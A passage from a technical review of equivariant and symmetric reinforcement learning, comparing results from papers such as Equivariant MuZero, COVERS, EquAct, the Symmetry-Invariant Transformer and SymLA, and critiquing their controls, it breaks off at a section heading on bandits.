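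The shortfall is puzzling because retraining could have removed it. Rotating the screen only rearranges exactly equivariant features, so rearranging the last layer's weights to match would restore the old action values and the old score of 125. Either retraining did not find those weights, or the rotation did not rearrange the features exactly. Because the agent was retrained, the test measures whether the old features are still useful on a rotated screen, not zero-shot transfer. The ordinary agent was also retrained and still lost 60% of its score.

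The comparison covers rotations only. A mirrored screen would have been a weak test anyway, since the Pacman maze is its own mirror image.

In Snake, the other game Mondal and colleagues used, food appears anywhere on the board and the snake can head in any direction, so the agent often meets rotated versions of earlier situations during training. After 3,000 episodes, the symmetric agent was collecting 30% more reward than the ordinary one. In Pacman, where the maze always has the same orientation, the symmetric agent had a slight lead in the early episodes that later vanished.

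### Turned mazes and new mazes

MuZero, a DeepMind agent that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, learns a world model and chooses its moves by searching through imagined futures. Deac, Weber and Papamakarios (2023), in *Equivariant MuZero*, built a version that is equivariant under quarter turns. Its encoder runs one ordinary network h on four views of the maze x, each a quarter turn g further round:

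E(x) = (h(x), h(gx), h(g²x), h(g³x)).

If the maze is rotated, the input is gx and the encoder returns (h(gx), h(g²x), h(g³x), h(x)). These are the same four arrays, each shifted by one place. The value network adds up one number from each array, so their order doesn't affect the result.

Symmetric networks do not automatically make the search symmetric, so Deac and colleagues proved that separately. At each imagined step, MuZero picks the action with the highest value of

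Q(a) + P(a) × c / (1 + N(a)),

where Q is the current estimate of the action's return, P is the policy network's suggestion, N counts how often the search has tried the action, and c grows with the total number of tries. At the start, all the counts and estimates are zero, in the original maze and in the turned one. Suppose they still correspond after some number of steps. Then the highest-scoring actions correspond as well, and so do the updated counts and estimates. By induction, the two searches match all the way through, provided that the agent breaks ties at random. MuZero then draws its actual move at random, with probabilities based on the counts. Two individual games may therefore differ, but the average returns are the same.

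Deac and colleagues trained agents on five small maps of MiniPacman, a simplified Pacman, and on 500 mazes of Chaser, a similar game from Procgen. They ran three seeds of each agent and tested it on the training mazes with new starting positions, on the same mazes turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and on new mazes. They published the results as learning curves, which show how the agents rank but not the exact differences between them.

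| Test in MiniPacman | Standard MuZero | Equivariant MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Turned training maps | Large drop | Same return as on the training maps |
| New maps | Large drop | High returns largely carry over |

The proof covers only the rotated maps, so the result on the new maps is more surprising. Standard MuZero's drop on both is easier to explain. If the map generator favours no orientation, a rotated map is just another new map to an agent without built-in symmetry, so there is no reason to expect rotated maps to be easier.

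Deac and colleagues also removed the symmetry from one part of the agent at a time. The MiniPacman agent did about as well with an ordinary policy network as the fully symmetric agent did. The policy network only suggests which actions to explore, and the search can probably correct poor suggestions using the value and reward predictions, which are still symmetric. With an ordinary encoder, the agent did no better than standard MuZero. Such an encoder represents a maze and its rotated copy in unrelated ways, so the later symmetric layers have no relation to preserve.

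In Chaser, which has a more complicated set of actions, Deac and colleagues used only the version with an ordinary policy network. The exact guarantee does not apply to that agent, but it still outperformed the others on all three tests. Deac and colleagues suspect that rotated mazes were not much easier for this agent than new ones. If so, its lead in Chaser came less from recognising copies than from learning more from the same 500 mazes.

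The advantage also depends on how much training data the agents have. In MiniPacman, the differences between agents shrank when all of them trained on 100 or more maps instead of five. Rotating the five maps would give at most 20, so training standard MuZero on all of them would have been easy, but none of the agents in the comparison received rotated copies.

### Goals on the other side of the table

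Robots are a harder test because a table and an arm are never perfectly symmetric. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* studies simulated arms that must move an object to a goal position. The agent learns without a hand-designed reward. One network summarises the current state and action, another summarises the goal, and training makes the two summaries similar when the action tends to lead to the goal. The agent uses this similarity as its value estimate.

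The symmetric version uses rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. Each summary consists of lists of eight numbers, with one number for each angle. If the scene and the goal turn together, both summaries shift by the same number of places, so their similarity does not change. The policy network is equivariant too.

For the transfer test, the agents trained only on goals in one quadrant of the workspace, with both horizontal offsets between 0 and r. The test goals came from the whole square, with offsets between −r and r. Rotating the training quadrant by multiples of 90° covers the other three quadrants, so every test goal is a rotated copy of a possible training goal. A quarter of the test goals are in the training quadrant, so an agent that always succeeded there and always failed elsewhere would score 25%.

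The symmetric agent did better than the ordinary one in both tasks, pushing an object and picking one up, and its results varied less between runs. Both agents did worse than agents trained on the whole workspace. The curves average three seeds according to the caption but four according to the text.

The drop is unexpected for the symmetric agent. If the task were exactly symmetric, the agent would learn as much from one quadrant as from all four. The most likely explanation is that the task is only roughly symmetric. The arm's base stays in place when the goal moves to the opposite side, so the arm has to reach differently.

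The lead also isn't entirely due to transfer. The symmetric agent learned faster and reached higher success rates even when both agents trained on the full workspace. It also did better with recorded data, especially when there were few recordings. With five demonstrations of a reaching task, it succeeded 90% of the time and the ordinary agent 57%. With ten, the rates were 97% and 90%. The quadrant test combines familiar and unfamiliar goals in one score, so it cannot separate better learning from better transfer.

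An ordinary agent outperformed the one with a rotation prior on a bin task where the goal's position hardly varied. The prior helps little there because the agent seldom needs to act on a rotated goal. Adding reflections to the rotations did not significantly improve performance in the one pushing task where the researchers tried it.

### Mirrored drawers and buttons

In *Continual Vision-based Reinforcement Learning with Group Symmetries*, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested reflected copies more directly. They gave a simulated robot a stream of 16 tasks in four groups: sliding a plate, pressing a button, closing a drawer and reaching a point. The four tasks in each group differed only by a half turn or one of two reflections, plus random shifts of up to 2 centimetres. For example, a drawer on the robot's left had a counterpart on its right.

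Their agent, COVERS, keeps a separate symmetric policy for each group and must infer which group it is facing. It compares the first few images of the new episodes with images stored for each policy, using features that rotations and reflections leave unchanged. If no stored group is close enough, it starts a new policy.

Liu and colleagues included agents with only one of these two ingredients, which shows what each contributes. The table gives success rates after training converged, averaged over five runs.

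| Task group | One ordinary policy | One symmetric policy | Several ordinary policies | Several symmetric policies (COVERS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate slide | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Button press | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Drawer close | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Goal reach | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Symmetry alone raised the average from 0.10 to 0.22, separate policies alone raised it to 0.60, and the two together raised it to 0.91. The best existing method in the comparison, which replays old experience and summarises recent history with a memory, scored 0.44. Symmetry made a large difference only when separate policies kept the agent from overwriting what it had learned about plates with what it learned about buttons.

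Even the increase from 0.60 to 0.91 may overstate what symmetry does for the policy itself. COVERS also needs the symmetric features to recognise that a mirrored drawer belongs with the original. An agent without them may sort the tasks badly and so divide its experience among the wrong policies. In the goal-reaching group, symmetry made almost no difference to agents with separate policies. There, the agent receives the goal's coordinates as numbers rather than having to find the goal in an image.

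The experiment by Liu and colleagues is good evidence that a symmetric agent pools its experience across copies of a task. They describe the result as generalisation to unseen but equivalent tasks, but the scores do not measure that, because all 16 tasks keep returning during training. By the time the agent is scored, it has practised closing the drawer on both sides, and the experiment gives no score for a first attempt at a copy.

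Moving the policies to a real arm lowered the success rates to 0.45 for the plate, 0.60 for the button, 0.65 for the drawer and 0.92 for reaching. In simulation, shifting the overhead camera at random by up to 5 centimetres in each direction cut the average success rate to 0.59 and the rate for button pressing to 0.08. The shift breaks the symmetry of the images, but Liu and colleagues tested only COVERS this way, so it is unclear whether an ordinary policy's success rate would have fallen less.

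### A comparison from imitation learning

*EquAct* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested a much larger symmetry group, all rotations and shifts in three dimensions. Its agent receives a 3D point cloud and a written instruction, and learns to predict the next gripper pose in a human-specified demonstration. Because the agent learns by imitation rather than from reward, the results indicate how symmetry affects a policy network, but not how it affects reinforcement learning.

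Zhu and colleagues used 18 simulated tasks from the RLBench benchmark, with 249 variations in all. In the standard version, objects appear at random positions on the table and at random angles about the vertical axis. In a second version, they also tilted an object in most tasks. If the ranges they list are in radians, the maximum tilt was about 7 degrees for a sliding block's surface and 34 degrees for a lamp base. The two baselines were SAM2ACT, which builds on a pretrained vision model, and 3D Diffuser Actor, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

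| Setting | EquAct | SAM2ACT | 3D Diffuser Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 100 demonstrations per task | 89.4 | 86.8 | 81.3 |
| Standard, 10 demonstrations | 60.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| Tilted, 10 demonstrations | 53.3 | 37.0 | 37.9 |

Tilting the objects lowered EquAct's score by about 7 points and the baselines' scores by 12 to 15. EquAct's lead over the better baseline grew from under 3 points with plenty of upright data to over 15 with a few tilted examples. One would expect this pattern if symmetry compensates for missing data.

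With ten demonstrations in the standard setting, EquAct beat the better of the two baselines on only 5 of the 18 tasks, tied on 2 and lost on 11. It still had the highest average because it won a few tasks by a wide margin, such as placing cups, where it scored 62 against 10. In the tilted setting, it won 14 tasks, tied on 2 and lost 2. The next table shows some of the extremes, with the standard score first and the tilted score second.

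| Task, 10 demonstrations | EquAct | SAM2ACT | 3D Diffuser Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert peg | 14 → 60 | 28 → 4 | 14 → 5 |
| Stack cups | 18 → 59 | 12 → 0 | 18 → 9 |
| Sweep to dustpan | 61 → 59 | 76 → 72 | 83 → 95 |
| Place wine | 95 → 14 | 68 → 40 | 82 → 73 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to EquAct doing worse when an object's pose is fixed, as in sweeping. That cannot explain the wine task, where the rack tilts by up to about 29 degrees and EquAct's score drops sharply. It is also unclear why tilting would make peg insertion four times as successful. Some of this is probably noise, since the same agent scored 45 instead of 95 on the wine task in a separate experiment on four standard tasks, also with ten demonstrations.

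Such a collapse is consistent with the theory. EquAct's guarantee applies when the whole scene rotates, including the gripper. A tilted wine rack on a level table is not a rotated copy of an upright rack on a level table, so the two scenes are in different orbits. The training demonstrations in the tilted setting also contained tilted objects. The test therefore measures how well each agent handles new poses from a familiar range after seeing ten examples, which is easier than handling tilts it has never seen.

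Zhu and colleagues also replaced one symmetric layer in each of two output networks with an ordinary transformer layer, and the average over four tasks fell from 52.8 to 12.3. In the main results, SAM2ACT averages 50 on the same four tasks without built-in rotation symmetry, so an ordinary policy can do quite well on them. The drop may therefore show only that an ordinary layer works badly in the middle of a network designed for symmetric ones, not that symmetry itself helps.

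On a real robot, EquAct succeeded in 65% of 40 attempts at four tasks, such as plucking a flower from a vase, compared with 12.5% for 3D Diffuser Actor.

### How much do these tests prove?

As with Wang's world models, the symmetric agent's equal scores in MiniPacman are mainly a check that the code works, so the ordinary agent's score is the informative one. In Wang's block-pushing task, five independently trained ordinary models averaged 9.6 degrees more error in the block's angle at unseen orientations than at familiar ones. The symmetric models had 1.0 degree less error at unseen orientations.

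How badly an ordinary agent fails depends heavily on what its designers let it observe, and this varies greatly between experiments.

| Experiment | Symmetry group | Training contexts | Runs | Rotated or reflected data for the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondal and colleagues, Pacman | 8 rotations and reflections | 1 screen | 5 | Only while retraining the last layer |
| Deac and colleagues, MiniPacman | 4 rotations | 5 maps | 3 | No |
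| Deac and colleagues, Chaser | 4 rotations | 500 mazes | 3 | No |
| *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* | 8 rotations | Goals in one quadrant | 3 or 4 | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Half turn and 2 reflections | 16 tasks | 5 | Yes, all copies are in the task stream |

The three experiments that kept the copies out of training altogether show that an ordinary network does not learn to handle rotation from a handful of mazes or a corner of a table. However, an engineer who knows the symmetry well enough to build it into a network could also have rotated the training mazes. Rotating the training data removed most of the deficit in Wang's ordinary models.

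Liu and colleagues' ordinary agents saw every copy in training and still did much worse than the symmetric agents, so symmetry can help even when training isn't artificially narrow. The benefit is different in this case, because the symmetric agent makes better use of practice on all the copies, which should raise its training return as well as its test return. Only the Pacman experiment gives exact scores for both agents on the original task and its copies. In that experiment, the symmetric agent gained about 49 points on the copies without a clear loss on the original.

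## Do the gains reach levels that are not copies of training levels?

The gains sometimes reach levels that are not copies of training levels, but their size varies widely, and most experiments can't separate the effect of symmetry from the effects of other changes to the network. When a test level has a new layout, new objects or a new goal, no transformation maps a training level onto it, so the equal-return proof does not apply. Symmetry can then help only indirectly, by letting the agent learn more from the same training levels.

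### How much is a rotated view worth?

An equivariant agent treats each training level as its whole orbit, meaning the level and all its rotated and reflected copies. A square has eight rotations and reflections, so 200 training levels give the agent up to 200 × 8 = 1,600 views. The number can be lower because, by the orbit formula that Mazouz and colleagues use, a level that is its own mirror image has at most four distinct views, and two training levels that are copies of each other have the same views.

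A new level is not among the 1,600 views, but it may contain parts that are. Suppose the agent trained on corridors that bend left around an enemy, and the new level has one that bends right. A network that applies the same filters in every orientation handles both bends the same way, while an ordinary network may have to learn them separately. This may be why Deac and colleagues' symmetric MuZero agent also did well on new MiniPacman maps.

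Still, 1,600 views provide less variety than 1,600 independent levels, because rotating a level changes only its orientation. Suppose one level in 500 contains a particular trap. A sample of 1,600 independent levels has a 96% chance of including the trap. A sample of 200 has a 33% chance, and rotating those levels does not raise that chance. Also, if the level generator produces every orientation equally often, an ordinary agent will already have seen many bends and junctions in several orientations, so some of the extra views are redundant.

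Even eight times as many independent training levels may not help much. If levels vary in d independent ways, having eight times as many divides the typical distance from a new level to the nearest training level by 8^(1/d). That distance halves when d = 3, but falls by only about 7% when d = 30.

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures the value of transformed copies for image classifiers. It fits curves of error against training-set size, with and without the copies, and works out how many extra original images would give the same improvement. If 200 images with copies did as well as 500 without, for example, the copies would be worth 300 extra images. For one kind of transformation, which produced images unlike the real ones, the benefit faded as the number of real images grew.

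Often fewer than eight symmetries are usable. In CoinRun, gravity rules out everything except left-right reflection, which leaves at most 400 views. Even the mirrored levels have limited use, because they put the coin at the left end, where the generator never puts it. A fixed viewpoint can also reduce the number of usable symmetries. If a robot with a forward-facing camera turns together with the whole building, its picture stays the same, so the rotation provides no new view.

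Interactions between objects also reduce the symmetry group. If two objects never affect each other, each can be rotated separately, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of quarter turns. If they can collide, only rotating both together is a symmetry, which leaves four. Wang points out that the model then has to learn about new relative arrangements from data.

### The Symmetry-Invariant Transformer

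Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara (2024) tested a symmetric network, the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer (SiT), on both kinds of new level. SiT is a modified vision transformer, a network that applies attention to patches of an image.

In ordinary attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each patch, called its query, key and value. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value it receives. With the lists stacked in tables Q, K and V, and d the length of a list, the output is

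softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

This formula doesn't include the positions of the patches, so the network could not distinguish a maze from a scrambled version of it. The usual remedy is to add position labels, but they also remove the rotation symmetry.

Weissenbacher and colleagues replace the labels with what they call graph symmetric attention:

softmax(sym[(G_q Q)(G_k K)ᵀ] / √d) G_v V.

Each G is a table of learned weights with one entry for every pair of patches, and pairs the same distance apart share a weight. A 3 × 3 grid of patches has 81 pairs but only six distances (0, 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8), so each table has six free weights per feature. The operation "sym" adds two scores, the one from patch i to patch j and the one from j to i. Rotations and reflections remain symmetries because they preserve distances, but most ways of scrambling the patches change some distances and so are no longer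 symmetries.

A reflection swaps left and right, which the agent may need to tell apart. An optional step therefore adds up the attention scores around small triangles of patches, with weights that depend on whether the path is clockwise or anticlockwise. Reflections reverse that direction but rotations do not, so the step keeps only the rotational symmetry.

Rotating an image moves its patches and turns the pixels inside each one. The network therefore applies attention both locally, among nearby pixels, and globally, among patches. The local windows extend into neighbouring patches, so turning a single patch in place is not an exact symmetry.

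Of the three versions, SiT passes on a summary that does not change under the symmetry, SeT passes on features that move with the image, and SieT combines the two.

#### New layouts and new goals

The first test used LavaCrossing, a grid world from the MiniGrid collection in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping into rivers of lava. The agents trained on easy and medium levels, which have fewer rivers than the hard ones. They could move forward, backward, left and right. An invariant agent chooses the same action when a level is rotated, which is correct if these directions are relative to where the agent is facing.

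The table gives the mean reward over 200 episodes after 20 million training steps. "CNN" is an ordinary convolutional network and "ViT" an ordinary vision transformer. The last column shows a SiT with only global attention.

| Levels | CNN | ViT | SiT | SiT, no local layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (training) | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Medium (training) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Rotated | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
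| Hard | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Goal in top-right corner | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Goal in random place | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

On rotated levels, SiT scored 0.91 and the CNN scored 0, as expected from the guarantee. On the hard levels, which are new layouts, the CNN scored slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. SiT did far better than the CNN when the goal moved to another corner, but it usually failed when the goal could be anywhere. SiT scored exactly the same with the goal in the bottom-left corner as in the top-right, so these two tests may be copies of each other and count as only one.

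The ordinary vision transformer is a poor control because it did not learn the training levels. It earned a reward of only about 0.24 in training, so its 0.15 on rotated levels is weak evidence about transfer.

Comparing different SiTs is more informative, because they all have the rotation symmetry. Without its local layer, SiT did as well as before on rotated levels, but its score on hard levels fell from 0.46 to 0.03. Removing one of its two global layers instead raised the score for a goal in the top-right corner from 0.71 to 0.90. Symmetry alone therefore cannot explain how well SiT handles levels that are not copies of training levels.

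#### Four Procgen games

The Procgen agents were trained with PPO under the usual protocol of 200 levels and 25 million steps. Weissenbacher and colleagues evaluated them on 20 other levels, using four seeds. The scores in the table are percentages on the normalised scale. "Symmetric CNN" is a convolutional network with all eight rotations and reflections built in. The large CNN's scores come from earlier work that trained on rotated images, while the other networks trained on randomly cropped ones.

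| | CNN | Symmetric CNN | ViT | SiT | SeT | SieT | Large CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveflyer | 4.0 | 13.4 | −1.8 | 59.7 | 4.6 | 34.5 | 18.0 |
| Starpilot | 36.3 | 28.1 | 6.7 | 31.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 | 44.6 |
| Fruitbot | 70.8 | 64.0 | 9.7 | 69.8 | 68.9 | 76.0 | 85.8 |
| Chaser | 10.6 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 35.6 | 50.1 | 54.0 | 44.6 |
| Average | 30.4 | 29.8 | 5.9 | 49.1 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 48.2 |

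SiT has about 66,000 weights, the CNN 79,000, the symmetric CNN 71,000, the vision transformer 216,000 and the large CNN 620,000. SiT's lead over the small networks therefore does not come from having more weights.

The most useful control here is the symmetric CNN, which has eight symmetries built in. It averaged about the same as the ordinary CNN, and a version with twice as many weights reached only 32.2. Changing to a symmetric transformer added about 19 points, so most of that gain probably comes from something in the transformer other than its symmetry.

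Caveflyer is an exception. It has the strongest rotation symmetry of the four games, and the symmetric CNN scored more than three times as much as the ordinary one in it. The game also accounts for three quarters of SiT's total lead over the CNN. The player steers a ship by turning and thrusting, so the right controls stay the same when the whole cave rotates. This fits with the invariant SiT scoring high and SeT scoring low. In Chaser, where the moves are directions on the screen, SeT did better than SiT.

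The training settings also differed. Weissenbacher and colleagues trained SiT with larger batches and fewer passes over the data than the large CNN's developers had used. They made the small CNN by reducing the number of channels in the large one, and a network designed for that size might have done better. SiT ran two to five times slower than a comparable vision transformer, so agents trained for the same number of steps used different amounts of computation.

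A better control would keep the transformer and change only which pairs of patches share weights. The designer could divide the 81 pairs at random into six groups of the same sizes, rather than group them by distance. This network would have the same number of weights and need the same computation, but would lack rotation symmetry. If the version that groups by distance still did better, its advantage would come from the geometry.

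Weissenbacher and colleagues also compared a small SieT with a CNN of about the same size on all 16 Procgen games. SieT scored higher on average, although there were several games that neither network learned properly. The researchers conclude that their design helps on unseen tasks and performs about as well as a CNN when training and test settings are the same. Part of the evidence for equal performance comes from Atari after only 100,000 steps. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the CNN scored −19 and SieT −20. Neither had learned much, so their similar scores in that game are weak evidence that SieT performs as well as a CNN.

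### Exploring unfamiliar buildings

Buildings are a more natural source of new layouts. *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (Liu and Okatani, 2021) studies a simulated robot that has to see as much of a building as possible in 1,000 steps. The paper starts from active neural SLAM, an existing system that draws a map as the robot moves. A policy network picks a distant target on the map, and other modules plan and follow a path to it.

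The policy's input is a map seen from above, so rotation is a sensible symmetry even though the robot's camera faces forward. Liu and Okatani applied the network's filters in four orientations. They also replaced its usual method of shrinking images with blur pooling, which responds more consistently when the map shifts. For the value estimate, they converted the features to polar coordinates around the centre of the map and averaged them around each circle, which keeps distance from the centre but discards direction.

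The researchers trained the agents on buildings from the Gibson dataset, mostly offices, and tested them on other Gibson buildings and on MP3D, which consists mainly of larger, less regular homes. The table gives the area covered in square metres, averaged over five runs. The last row is for agents trained on MP3D.

| Training → test | Ordinary | Symmetric | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson → Gibson | 32.9 | 33.7 | 0.8 |
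| Gibson → MP3D | 76.3 | 84.4 | 8.1 |
| MP3D → MP3D | 80.8 | 86.2 | 5.4 |

The symmetric agent's lead grows from 2% within Gibson to 11%, or 8.1 square metres, in MP3D. About two thirds of that larger lead seems to be a general advantage in large buildings rather than a benefit specific to unfamiliar data, because the symmetric agent was also 5.4 square metres ahead when both agents had trained on MP3D. The remaining 2.7 arises because training on Gibson instead of MP3D lost the ordinary agent 4.5 square metres and the symmetric one only 1.8. Results varied enough between runs that this difference could be chance.

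The agent is only roughly symmetric. Its policy ends in ordinary layers, and its value estimate still changed when Liu and Okatani rotated the map, though in MP3D it changed about half as much as the ordinary agent's. Without the polar averaging, the agent did worse but still beat the ordinary agent. It did even worse when they replaced the polar averaging with an average over the whole map, which also made the value estimate insensitive to position.

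All these versions have both the rotated filters and blur pooling, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes. Adding blur pooling alone to the ordinary agent would show this. Another useful control would be a network with as many feature maps as the symmetric one but no weights shared between orientations.

### Changing the size of a team

Changing the team size takes an agent outside its training orbits, because a rotation cannot turn a battle between small teams into one between larger teams. In *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of change in SMACv2, a collection of small StarCraft II battles. They trained teams of five units and then changed the number of units without further training.

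Theirs is a graph network, so it accepts any number of units. It gives each unit i a list of ordinary features and a position u_i. Pairs of units exchange messages m_ij that depend on their features and the distance between them. Each layer then updates the positions:

u_i′ = φ₂(m_i) u_i + C Σ_{j≠i} (u_i − u_j) φ(m_ij),

where φ and φ₂ are small learned networks, m_i is the sum of the messages for unit i, and C is a constant. If the whole battlefield rotates, the distances stay the same and the positions rotate, so the output rotates too.

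The factor φ₂ fixes a problem unrelated to rotation. In an earlier equivariant network without φ₂, an untrained unit tends to move in roughly the direction of its own position vector. A unit two steps to the right of its target would tend to move further right, and would move left only about 2% of the time. McClellan and colleagues found that φ₂ removes this bias and speeds up early learning in a simple navigation task. Two rotation-equivariant networks can therefore learn at very different speeds.

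The table compares its win rates with those of an ordinary graph network. SMACv2 has three factions, each with its own kinds of unit.

| Faction | Symmetric, 5 units | Symmetric, 8 units | Ordinary, 5 units | Ordinary, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Protoss | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Zerg | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

For every faction, the symmetric network wins more often with eight units, but its lead was larger in training. For Protoss, the lead falls from 0.23 in training (Δ_train) to 0.16 with eight units (Δ_test), so the symmetric network has the larger generalisation gap, as it does for the other two factions. It had learned to fight better, and some of that advantage carried over to larger teams, but it did not cope better with the change in size.

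McClellan and colleagues ran another test that separates the two kinds of novelty. They trained five units that always started on the left of the map, then tested seven units that started on the left or right.

| Faction | Symmetric, left | Ordinary, left | Symmetric, right | Ordinary, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Protoss | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Zerg | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

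When only the team size changed, the symmetric network had no overall advantage, and for Zerg it was clearly worse. When the starting side changed as well, it won at least twice as often as the ordinary network for every faction. As the theory predicts, symmetry did not help the team fight with seven units, but it let the team use its existing skill on the other side of the map.

The ordinary graph network is a good control for the graph structure, but McClellan and colleagues did not give the two networks the same number of weights. Doing so would matter most for the five-unit battles, where the symmetric network's lead cannot be due to unseen starting positions.

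### Reusing skills for new goals

An agent can also prepare for new goals by learning a set of reusable movements before it has any task. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, added symmetry to an existing method of this kind called METRA. The agent receives a random vector z, which stands for a skill, and earns the reward

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

for moving from state s to s′, where φ is a learned description of the state. Different vectors therefore lead to movements in different directions. Chang and colleagues make φ equivariant. If the state and z rotate together, the reward does not change, so a robot that has learned to walk north can walk east when z turns by 90 degrees.

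The researchers tested a four-legged robot with quarter-turn symmetry and another, controlled from images, with left-right symmetry. The symmetric agents covered more of the floor during skill learning. The researchers then froze the skills and trained a second policy to choose among them to reach goals. This policy earned higher returns than METRA with less training.

The skills were learned without these goals, but the second policy practises reaching them, so this is faster learning on a new task rather than zero-shot transfer. The method makes both the skills and the policies symmetric. Testing METRA's ordinary skills with a symmetric second policy would show which of the two matters. In the image-based test, Chang and colleagues also recoloured the floor to make its appearance consistent with the reflection symmetry, which designers can't usually do outside a simulator.

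Even there, the symmetry was temporary. When the image-based robot had two mirrored goals, the second policy at first chose skills that were close to mirror images of each other. By its third choice, the skills had begun to diverge because the robot had rolled over in ways that were not mirror images.

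## Can a symmetric learning rule help an agent learn a new kind of task?

A symmetric policy can solve a rotated maze at the first attempt, but if the rewards or controls change, the agent has to discover the change from the rewards it receives. Some researchers have therefore moved the symmetry from the policy to the learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into better behaviour. With a symmetric learning rule, an agent learns a relabelled task exactly as well as the original. It still has to practise the new task, so transfer here means learning quickly.

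### How a learner can memorise

In black-box meta-reinforcement learning, a single network with a memory is both the policy and the learning rule. At each step it receives an observation, its previous action and the reward for that action, and it updates its memory, which carries over from one episode to the next. During training, an outer loop adjusts the network's weights to maximise the total reward over a "lifetime" of several episodes. The weights then stay fixed, and the agent learns a new task only by updating its memory.

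*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail using a bandit, a slot machine with several arms that each pay out with their own unknown probability. If the first of two arms is much better in every training bandit, the network learns to pull that arm immediately, whatever rewards it gets. This is the best possible behaviour on the training bandits, but it involves no learning, so the network will keep pulling the first arm in a new bandit where the second is better.

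Suppose the good arm gives 1 point with probability 0.9, the bad arm gives 1 point with probability 0.1, and a lifetime is 100 pulls. The memorising network averages 90 points in training and 10 when the arms are swapped. A symmetric learner can't favour either arm at the start. If it pulls the bad arm five times before settling on the good one, it averages 95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 86 points in both cases. That is 4 points fewer than the network in training (Δ_train = −4) and 76 more when the arms are swapped (Δ_test = 76). Any symmetric learner averages at least 0.4 points fewer than the network in training, because its first pull is wrong half the time.

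Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms avoid this kind of memorisation because they use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Backpropagation changes the weight from input a to output b by

Δw_ab = −α x_a δ_b,

where α is the step size, x_a is the input and δ_b is an error signal at the output. Every weight follows the same formula. If two inputs change places, their weights simply exchange roles, and if the initial weights all come independently from one distribution, learning goes equally well on average. The trained policy depends on the order of the inputs, but the rule that produced it doesn't. For outputs, the objective must also treat all actions alike. A black-box network has separate weights for each number in its memory, so the outer loop can give each arm its own rule.

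### One small network per weight

Kirsch and colleagues built a black-box learner, SymLA ("symmetric learning agents"), that has the same symmetries as backpropagation. It starts from an ordinary layer with one input per observation and one output per action, and replaces each weight with a small LSTM. With four observations and two actions, there are eight LSTMs. They share parameters θ, but each has its own memory h_ab.

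Let x_a be observation a, let u_b be 1 if the previous action was b and 0 otherwise, and let r be the last reward. Each LSTM updates its memory by

h_ab ← f_θ(h_ab, x_a, u_b, r, F_b, B_a).

F_b and B_a are messages, each a list of eight numbers, that the LSTMs computed on the previous round:

F_b = Σ_a p_θ(h_ab) and B_a = Σ_b q_θ(h_ab).

The forward message F_b combines what all the inputs contribute to action b. The backward message B_a carries information from the actions back to input a, as error signals do in backpropagation. The functions p_θ and q_θ are also the same everywhere. After two rounds, the first number in F_b becomes the score for action b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. SymLA does not compute gradients during a lifetime, so the outer loop has to find a way for the agent to learn from these messages.

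Now suppose someone swaps the two action buttons. The LSTMs for the first button receive the signals that those for the second would have received, and vice versa. They all follow the same formula, and their initial memories come from the same distribution, so each group develops as the other would have. The sums don't depend on the order of their terms. The same argument works for observations, so for any reordering g of the inputs and actions of task c,

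J_life(θ, gc) = J_life(θ, c),

where J_life is the average reward over a lifetime. This is the equal-return result again, with a lifetime of learning in place of one episode. With four observations and two actions it covers 24 × 2 = 48 versions of each task. Because θ doesn't grow with the layer, the designer can also add an observation or action by adding more LSTMs.

SymLA takes a lot of computation. Its outer loop uses evolution strategies, a search method that tries many slightly altered copies of θ and moves towards those that earn more reward. Outside the bandit experiments, it tested 512 copies for ten lifetimes each, with 500 steps per lifetime, at each of 20,000 updates. That is about 51 billion environment steps in total. Each LSTM has a memory of 16 numbers, so SymLA is about 16² = 256 times slower than a black-box network with as many weights as SymLA has LSTMs. Kirsch and colleagues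 note that fewer LSTMs may be enough, since each can store more than one weight.

### What SymLA could learn

Kirsch and colleagues compared SymLA with MetaRNN, an ordinary black-box learner. In all but the last experiment, they averaged results over three meta-training runs and 100 test runs. With so few meta-training runs, differences between them could easily hide a modest advantage for either learner.

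#### Familiar and unfamiliar bandits

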